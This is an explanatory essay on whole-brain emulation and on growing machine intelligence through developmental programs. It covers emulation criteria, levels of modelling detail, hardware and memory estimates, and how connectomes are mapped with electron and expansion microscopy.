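# Whole-brain emulation and the reverse-engineering of brain development as routes to machine intelligence

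## What does it mean to copy a brain, and what would it mean to grow one?

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, gives the standard definition. The developmental route is a proposal to grow a machine intelligence instead of copying a finished brain. Researchers would work out how a genome and a growing embryo build a brain, then run a similar growth process to make the machine intelligence. Both proposals are often called reverse-engineering the brain.

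### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its dendrites, which are short branching fibres, collect signals from other cells, and its axon, usually a single longer fibre, carries signals away. Most of these signals are spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond that a neuron fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. A synapse is a junction between two neurons. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of the synapse is the size of that effect.

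Neural activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over longer periods it creates and removes them. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it underlies learning. A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that alters how neurons respond to their inputs, often across many cells at once. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008. Because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness, they thought a model would probably have to include all their interactions. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses, but it omits most of the chemistry.

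The genome is an organism's complete DNA, and nearly every cell in the body carries a copy. Cells differ because they use different parts of it. Gene expression is the process of reading a gene and making its product, usually a protein. Which genes a cell expresses, and when, helps determine whether it divides, becomes a neuron or sends an axon towards a distant target. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, put the human brain at 100 trillion connections and the genome at about 30,000 active genes. On those figures, the genome is too small to list every connection and has to work as a set of rules for growing them.

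### The copy

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the low-level functions of the original. An emulator of an old computer models what the processor and memory do to the stored bits and ignores the currents in the chips, though Sandberg and Bostrom note that an analogue video effect might require a model of the electronics too. The hard question for whole-brain emulation is which properties of a brain correspond to the bits and which to the currents. Emulation is possible only if there is scale separation, meaning a level of detail below which the parts can safely be left out.

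*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of brain emulation. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices and trace the neurons through them. They then build a model with the mapped wiring and adjust its unknown quantities until it reproduces the recorded activity. The report counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the original brain's neurons, a threshold it had to set itself because the field uses the term so loosely.

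On this view, nobody would need to understand why the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom ask for a database of the low-level facts about one brain and for the update rules by which its neurons and synapses change state, both from moment to moment and over longer periods. The model should then be intelligent, as the tissue is, whether or not the experimenters can explain why. They add, however, that some understanding of function is necessary to tell which data matter and to check whether the model is right.

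A simulation, in their usage, mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. A footnote in the roadmap puts this in symbols. Let a system S have a state x(t), which for a brain would be every relevant voltage, concentration and synaptic strength at time t. The state changes according to dynamics f under inputs I, and a function g turns the state into outputs O:

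x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T has its own state X, dynamics F and output function G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. (The inequality in the footnote, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, is stricter than the wording around it because it bounds the gap between the states.) T emulates S if, in addition, F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For example, two pocket calculators can both show 56 for 7 × 8 even though their dynamics differ. One multiplies, while the other uses its G alone to look the answer up in a stored table.

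No model of a brain could meet the strict definition for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that met this standard would still diverge from the original, but it would do something the original might equally well have done.

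Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

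Even a lifetime record of everything a person senses and does would not hold enough information to recover every synapse in their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that such a record would contain under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. That leaves less than two bits per synapse, and some of those bits would be needed to specify which neurons each synapse joins. The comparison does not establish how many synapses a copy must get right before friends of the original would accept it, and a very good simulation might pass for the person in most conversations.

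### Degrees of success

The roadmap grades success on a ladder.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a chosen size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with each object in the brain matched to one in the model |
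| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of the scanned brain than to any other, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular human role, such as a job |
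| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom largely set aside levels 6a to 6c as too poorly understood to test. The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for comparing the two routes. A human emulation at level 4 could learn a language and hold a conversation, but it would not be a particular person. At level 5 it would know what the scanned person knew. The roadmap proposes testing this in animals by training a snail or an insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

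An emulation that gets no further than level 4 is still based on one brain, not on averages over many, because level 4 comes after the scan of a single brain at level 1b. The result is generic, however. It could well be a failed attempt at level 5, in which the scan preserved the brain's general plan but lost the fine differences that distinguished it from other brains. The roadmap says that a model assembled from general data about a species would not be a true emulation, since it isn't based on any individual.

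### The grown system

The developmental proposal also has three stages. Researchers would first find the program by which a genome builds a brain, then run it, or something that works the same way, until it produced a network, and finally let the network learn from experience. The proposal's best-known advocate is Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Freie Universität Berlin who wrote *The Self-Assembling Brain*. He calls the middle stage algorithmic growth, because the genome's information unfolds step by step and the result appears only when the process runs.

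Hiesinger objects that present AI skips this stage. In *Biology as Model*, a 2021 Freie Universität Berlin interview, he points out that the artificial networks engineers design can do nothing until they have learned, while babies are born with a form of intelligence and with brains that growth has already wired. He adds that human intelligence requires the whole process of growing and learning: "There is no shortcut!" He offers this as a hypothesis, and the observation about babies does not establish it, because growth may not be the only way to produce a well-prepared network. Christoph Benzmüller, the computer scientist interviewed with him, replied that people had already tried to simulate a genome mathematically and to let networks adapt their own wiring.

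In the roadmap's notation, an emulator has to measure x, the state of an entire adult brain, and know f, the rule for how that state changes. The developmental route starts from a tiny x, a single cell with its genome, but its f must cover far more because it has to add, place and connect cells, and x gains new variables during the run. The inputs I, meaning upbringing and experience, must then supply the information a scan would have captured directly.

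Versions of the proposal differ on how closely the growth has to follow biology. At one extreme, one could try to model a real embryo, with its proteins and migrating cells. At the other, Najarro and colleagues put a copy of the same small program into every unit of an artificial network, which in some experiments begins as a single unit. Each copy uses local information to determine whether its unit should divide and how strong its connections should be. An earlier paper, *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019), also starts from one computational "cell" and bases its wiring procedure on the development of the mammalian visual system. Neither system contains a model of any human or animal brain.

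So the ladder of success fits this route badly. A faithful model of human development might meet the standard of level 4, a full human range of behaviour and learning, but it could not reach level 5 because there is no original for it to resemble. An abstract growth program need not produce anything typical of a species, and its makers would judge it, like other AI, by what it can do.

### The brain's learning algorithm

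People often confuse copying or growing a brain with a separate project, finding the brain's learning procedure and using it in a system that engineers otherwise design by hand. This project belongs to brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles or circuits from neuroscience without copying or growing a brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of a 2013 program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. The program drew on hippocampal replay, the brain's rehearsal of past experience, and on learning from reward as dopamine neurons do.

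Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed this third idea at length. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning algorithms, for instance in the cortex, and specific evolved reflexes in older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he argues that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding it in full, and compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Byrnes and Hiesinger agree that a brain does not begin blank, but they disagree about whether engineers could write the innate part themselves or, as Hiesinger holds, would have to grow it.

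### Where the proposals came from

The idea of making a young mind and educating it goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult-level program by hand. As a quicker route, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones, in a faster version of evolution. Turing equated the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, which leaves out the embryo. An animal's genes produce its structure only through a long process of growth. Turing was soon studying that process himself. In a letter to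 the zoologist J. Z. Young, as summarised by the Turing archive at King's College, Cambridge, Turing (1951) connected his new mathematical theory of embryology with the structure of the brain, which the embryo's genetic machinery must be able to produce.

Emulation came out of science fiction and computer engineering. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929, and the idea of storing minds in a computer to a 1956 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised a technical version in *Mind Children* (1988), in which software takes over from a conscious brain one neuron at a time. The first careful engineering study was Ralph Merkle's report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). His approach relied on electron microscopes and automated image analysis, and he expected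 a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections within a few decades. Merkle also took part in a Future of Humanity Institute workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants discussed feasibility and set aside ethics and personal identity, and their discussions led to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap favours Merkle's approach over Moravec's because replacing neurons in a living brain would require everything needed to scan a dead one, plus a working interface to the tissue. The field has stayed small; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its aims.

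If both routes succeeded completely, a copy would start as an adult with memories, and a grown system as an infant without them.

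## What must be true of the brain, and of computers, for a copy to work?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks, as long as they knew its parts and the rules by which those parts change. In their example, the brain binds the features of an object into one concept using coherent oscillations, rhythms in which many neurons fire in step. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the modellers have never heard of this theory of binding.

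They also concede that some functional understanding is unavoidable, so the claim is more modest than it sounds. It replaces a theory of the whole brain with theories of its parts, which helps only if modellers can describe each part without describing everything inside it, down to the atoms.

### Where the detail can stop

Scale separation lets modellers ignore finer detail. Two sets of processes that differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or duration can become uncoupled, and the larger or slower set then follows its own laws. In a laser, atoms interacting with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field produce a few large patterns of light, called modes, and a physicist can predict how the modes grow and decay from equations that leave out the atoms. A turbulent fluid has no such gap between its large and small motions, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the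 small ones too.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can sometimes grow until it changes behaviour. This is a reason to be wary of models that average neurons into large groups. It does not show that single molecules matter, because the experimenters disturbed whole cells.

An emulation might be able to leave out detail below a certain level, and there are several candidates for that cut-off. At the synapse, a simple rule for how signals change its strength might replace the chemistry. Inside the cell, a model might track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could simulate cortical minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons, without simulating the neurons in them. They consider a cut-off at the level of atoms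 likely, but a model that detailed would need a great deal of computing power. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

One proposal for finding how much detail a copy needs is to model a small piece of nervous system at several resolutions and compare each model with the tissue. The retina is a promising candidate because researchers can reach it easily and know roughly what it does. If a coarse model reproduces the retina's computations, finer detail is unnecessary for emulating the retina. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too coarse or might have the right level of detail but the wrong parameter values. Strong evidence against scale separation, the idea that detail below some level can be ignored, would require a series of models in which each finer one succeeded where the coarser one had failed, with no sign of the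 improvement levelling off.

### Computability, components and bodies

Emulation also assumes that brain activity is computable, meaning that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could calculate it. Any part that is not computable must not affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that digital values can be as precise as anyone likes, in reply to the common objection that brains are analogue and computers digital. Storing a signal in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit, so a modeller can add bits until the rounding error is smaller than the noise from heat and unreliable synapses. A clear case of a mental ability that no Turing machine could match would refute the assumption of computability. Repeated failures of emulation with no other explanation would be weaker evidence against it.

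Some physicists have proposed that the brain relies on quantum computation. If it does, an emulation would need a quantum computer and new scanning methods. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that the relevant quantum states last 10⁻¹³ seconds or less. That is about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect neural activity, though supporters of the proposal argue that something in the cell might protect the states for longer.

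Component tractability is the assumption that researchers can understand the brain's parts, at the chosen level of detail, well enough to simulate them. It would fail if models of a single neuron or synapse kept making wrong predictions even after thorough measurement. Simulating the atoms instead would not solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that atom-by-atom simulations of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, usually cover less than a microsecond, and a few microseconds at best. The channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

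Plasticity is the least certain component. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. The simple form of this rule does not account for known effects of firing frequency and bursts. More elaborate rules account for some of these effects, but a rule that fits results from a laboratory protocol may still fail in a behaving animal.

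Simulation tractability requires that a computer that could practically be built can simulate the brain at the lowest level that matters. This condition would fail if that level were, say, the random motion of single molecules. Simulating that would take 10⁴³ operations per second by the 2008 estimate, while El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, performs fewer than 2 × 10¹⁸.

Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. The spinal cord complicates this because it learns too. A brain attached to a generic cord might need months of subjective time to adapt, during which its simulated body would be nearly paralysed. Emulating the original cord as well would add little computation, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. Body chemistry is also manageable on Sandberg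 and Bostrom's figures, which put it at about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how closely the simulated body must match the original. Motor skills depend on the length and weight of particular limbs, and hormones affect temperament. But people lose limbs, or replace a damaged cochlea with an implant, without becoming someone else. The assumption that a simplified body is enough would be doubtful if an accurate brain model behaved correctly only in a full model of its own body.

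### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala proposed a scale of levels for modelling the brain at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Each level from 4 to 10 adds to what the levels above it in the table contain. The last two columns give Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for running a human brain in real time, where they made them.

| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
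|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in classic AI | – | – |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | – | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ (as printed) | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
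| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | – | – |

Models lower in the table require less understanding but more computing power. A level 1 model would need a theory of what each part of the mind does, but might then take little computing power to run. At level 10 the physics is mostly familiar, but the modeller needs an enormous number of simple facts about where each molecule is. Emulation depends on there being a level in the middle of the table where the rules are simple enough to discover and the facts few enough to collect.

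The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that emulation would need a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought capturing a particular brain would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or deeper to fully capture the effects of ion channels, internal chemical signals and random synaptic transmission. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5.

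This was the opinion of a small group, most of whom were already interested in emulation. Even if they were right, their answer leaves a very wide range, because by the 2008 estimates a level 6 model needs ten million times as much arithmetic as a level 4 model.

### What a wiring model might leave out

Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, the brain cells other than neurons, and affect nearby neurons. Glia can also release transmitters that excite or inhibit those neurons, although biologists long thought glia only supported them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if an emulation had to include these effects in fine detail, it would need at least ten times as much storage. Computation would increase by a smaller factor, because glial calcium changes over seconds and a model could update it less often than spikes.

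Neuromodulators are harder to include because they travel outside the wiring. In one set of simulations, dopamine released at a single synapse remained detectable up to 20 micrometres away, far beyond the synapse. A model of this needs the shape of the spaces between cells and the right list of chemicals, as well as a list of connections. In 2003, 150 to 200 receptors of the relevant type encoded in the human genome still had no known signalling partner, and one estimate was that these would lead researchers to about 50 more transmitters.

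A gap junction is a cluster of channels that joins two neurons directly and lets electric current pass between them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe gap junctions as relatively rare in mammals, though present in the retina and parts of the brainstem. They are easy to miss because the gap is about 2 nanometres wide, and connectome projects usually aim for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

The molecular state of the synapse is perhaps the most serious worry. Researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to synaptic plasticity. Many may do the same few basic jobs, in which case a handful of numbers per synapse would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom think those numbers would cover most of what experimenters observe, but they do not know whether a model could reproduce every form of plasticity without simulating gene expression.

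Benzodiazepines act on one family of receptors and can impair the formation of new memories in a patient who can still hold a sensible conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong receptor chemistry might likewise seem normal for an hour but learn the wrong things over a year. A brain's scale separation could therefore be good for the next few seconds of activity but poor for learning.

Sandberg and Bostrom rated each complication by how likely emulation was to need it and how much trouble it would cause. They rated unknown neuromodulators as very likely to be needed but a minor problem, and glia as possibly needed and also minor. They thought emulation was very unlikely to need any of the features they rated as "profound" problems, such as quantum computation. These were informal judgements, and the one about neuromodulators looks too optimistic, because elsewhere in the same roadmap they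 call building quantitative models of how the modulators interact "a sizeable challenge". Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list glia, neuromodulators, gap junctions and specific proteins among the features whose importance researchers poorly understand.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

A result from a much smaller nervous system suggests that a copy could contain many errors and still work. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the gut in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives contractions of the foregut.

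Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the group of electrically coupled neurons that sets the pace and two for the types of neuron that fire in turn with it. They then simulated more than 20 million versions, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity. The researchers concluded that these strengths and properties might also vary considerably from one animal to the next.

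This is good news for a species-generic emulation, level 4 on the ladder of success. Many combinations of values seem to produce the rhythm. If it had required one exact value for every property, small measurement errors would have destroyed it. Not every combination works, however, because the values have to suit each other. In a working circuit, a strong synapse may make up for a neuron that is hard to excite. A modeller who averages the values from several healthy animals could therefore end up with a circuit that does not work.

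Real neurons may find suitable combinations by themselves. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their excitation near a target level. An emulation that included this process might correct some of its own errors, but it might also settle on a working combination that differs from the original animal's.

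This makes it hard to emulate an individual, because the scanned animal had one particular set of values, which can't be determined from its rhythm. A modeller who adjusts the parameters until the model matches a recording can get a perfect match with the wrong set. The mistake might show only when conditions changed, for instance when a neuromodulator arrived or the animal learned something. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they want experimenters to switch chosen neurons on and off and record how the rest respond. The problem is worse for a person than for a crab, because memories and skills probably consist largely of differences that leave generic human behaviour intact.

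The evidence comes from three model cells and one simple output, and a circuit that has to store thousands of memories may have far fewer acceptable settings. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich critically examined whether a large database of models can establish how real circuits are built. Measurements on animals are needed to show whether real circuits use a combination that works in simulation.

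### The least that would count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues set criteria for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have before they would call it an emulation rather than a simulation. They rate models on seven dimensions. The table compares the two ends of their scale, the second of which is labelled "minimal brain emulation".

| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation |
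|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | Not specified | Several compartments per neuron |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
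| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster |

This demanding minimum includes the growth and pruning of connections, which Sandberg and Bostrom also considered likely to matter for learning. They were more willing to leave out the birth of new neurons, which an emulation could probably ignore if it only had to run faithfully for a few days. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, meaning how well a model's predictions match the animal, as a separate question, so a model could meet every criterion and still be a bad copy. None of the existing models they rated scored highly on every dimension.

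### Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips

The 2008 computing estimates come from a short multiplication. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations to update each one, and 1,000 updates per second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ operations per second

Their table lists 10¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of ten for these inputs. That figure would be correct for 10¹⁴ connections, the number Najarro and colleagues give for the human brain.

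At level 5, the model divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, small segments that each have a single voltage. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per update and is updated 10,000 times per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. (The table labels the 1,000 operations as per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹.) Level 6 has 10¹⁶ smaller compartments with 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities to update and a total of 10²⁵ operations per second.

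Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities are much lower than those for emulating it, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as its results. Hans Moravec estimated about 10¹⁴ instructions per second by comparing the retina with image-processing programs and scaling up to the whole brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates of the hardware needed to run two kinds of brain model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The more complex one gives each neuron five compartments with explicit ion channels, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. They found that one modern graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, could simulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of chips and a human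 brain a very large one. Both models omit neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so neither would qualify as a minimal brain emulation or form lasting memories. The estimates also exclude the resources needed to fit the models to data.

The mouse brain shows that memory is now a greater obstacle than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one, counting only its neurons, would take around 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four.

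Computers' arithmetic has improved faster than their ability to move data. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, this compounds to a factor of about 59,000 for arithmetic, 110 for reading memory and 29 for communication. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. It limits brain models because updating a synapse takes very little arithmetic but requires fetching that synapse's data.

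The more complex model can be worked through for a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second. If each synapse takes 8 operations per update, the synapses need 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The neurons add only 2 per cent, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Three separate limits then determine how many chips this would take, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

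- **Arithmetic.** An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the model needs about 209,000 chips. (Advertised speeds are much higher, but they count circuits for multiplying large, dense matrices, which a sparse brain model can't readily use.)
- **Holding the data.** At 16 bytes per synapse the model occupies 2.7 petabytes, or 2.7 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this takes 34,000 chips.
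- **Reading the data.** Fetching 16 bytes for every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes per second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so this takes some 9 million chips.

Reading memory is by far the tightest of the three limits. Most of that reading is unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only a few times a second and nearly all the updates are made when nothing has happened. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the last update. With an average of one spike per neuron per second, and about 100 operations for each spike at each synapse, the whole model needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is about what 5,000 chips can perform. The amount of memory read falls by a factor of more than 2,000.

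The model still has to store its data, and an idle synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one. Long-term plasticity would also require extra numbers for each synapse, which brings the total to between 3 and 5 petabytes, depending on how precisely the model stores them. Storing 3 petabytes takes nearly 40,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes per chip. Getting down to 10,000 would mean deleting most of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work without them. So 10,000 to 40,000 chips is a reasonable range for this model only if the savings work. Newer chips have more memory, so 3 petabytes would fit on about 10,400 Blackwell Ultras.

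Communication between the chips then limits how fast the emulation can run. The event-driven method saves work on synapses, but the neurons still advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange spikes and stay synchronised. At real-time speed, they have 100 microseconds for each step. At ten times that speed they would have 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic for the neurons alone would take about 11 on a cluster of 20,000 H100s, even at reduced precision. At a hundred times real time, each step would last one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to go from one chip to another and back.

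## How is a brain's wiring mapped, and how far has the mapping got?

The hardware estimates assume the wiring diagram already exists, but nobody has one for a human brain or any other whole mammalian brain. The basic method of slicing, imaging and tracing a dead brain has changed little since the 1980s.

Brain wiring is hard to map because its parts are so small. Zanichelli and colleagues put the thinnest axons at about 50 nanometres across and synapses at 200 to 800 nanometres, so connectome projects aim for a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan.

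### From a brain to a stack of images

As the animal dies, researchers perfuse its brain with chemicals that fix the tissue's structure in place. They then remove the brain and, for electron microscopy, usually stain it with osmium or another heavy metal. Heavy atoms strongly scatter the microscope's electron beam, so the stained cell membranes stand out in the images.

There are two main ways to cut the tissue. One is to slice it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, collect them on a support such as a wafer, and image them one by one. The other is to image the face of an intact block, remove a thin layer, and image the new face. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which gives very fine resolution in depth. A diamond knife removes thicker layers but is faster over large areas. Only the first method keeps the tissue after imaging, so that a section can be imaged again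 if the first image turns out badly.

The fastest machines split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but sample changes and repairs reduce the average to roughly 100 to 200 million.

Software then has to align the images, a step called registration. Small movements and imaging faults shift one image relative to the next, and misalignment is a leading cause of tracing errors. The best software has cut genuine misalignments to 0.06 per cent of image pairs in some datasets. But an axon one millimetre long, imaged every 20 nanometres, passes through 50,000 images, so at that rate it would cross about 30 misaligned pairs.

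### Tracing, synapses and proofreading

Neural networks then group the voxels that belong to the same cell. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and fills outwards until it reaches the membrane. Other networks find the synapses. Electron microscope images also show how large each synapse is, which is a rough guide to its strength. In the worm, for example, researchers estimated strength by counting how many consecutive sections a synapse spanned.

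Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons into one. Troidl, Knittel and colleagues (2025), in *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers*, say part of the difficulty is that the usual networks process only a small stretch of a neuron at a time. Two axons that touch may look like one axon up close, even though their combined shape would be absurd for a neuron. Their model uses the shape of the whole cell.

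People still have to find and correct the remaining errors. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) calls automatic reconstructions "exceptionally accurate" but says large connectomes still need proofreading. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 emulation report, says proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron.

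PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research and its collaborators, automates much of this checking. It first breaks the image into high-confidence fragments and generates many ways of joining them. A second network, trained on human-verified neurons, then scores how much each proposed shape looks like a real neuron. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method, and they calculate that a proofreader could get through up to 84 times as much tissue.

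The 84-fold gain is an upper figure, measured against earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. It comes from high-quality electron microscope images of one region. The system may do worse on damaged sections or tissue with differently shaped cells.

### Adding the chemistry

Electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shapes of cells very well but reveal little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors its synapses have, or which ion channels sit in its membrane. Two synapses of the same size can therefore look alike but work differently. Researchers can see specific molecules with a light microscope by attaching fluorescent labels to them, but the wavelength of light limits the resolution to roughly 250 nanometres.

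Expansion microscopy gets round the limit by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak a slice of fixed brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the proteins so they can move apart, and add water. The gel swells evenly in every direction and carries the proteins with it. Routine methods enlarge tissue 4 to 16 times in each dimension, and repeated rounds of expansion can enlarge it more than 40 times.

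Zanichelli and colleagues describe a version called LICONN that is good enough to trace neurons. It labels proteins throughout the tissue, expands the tissue more than once, and images it with a standard light microscope. In mouse cortex and hippocampus, its resolution was about 20 nanometres laterally and 50 in depth. In the same samples, labels distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and marked a protein that forms gap junctions in astrocytes, a type of glial cell. The team also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, so in future projects researchers may not have to stain for every molecule they want to map.

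LICONN is slow. It took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres, at about 17 million voxels per second. The tracing still needed manual proofreading. Faster light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains, but at lower resolution.

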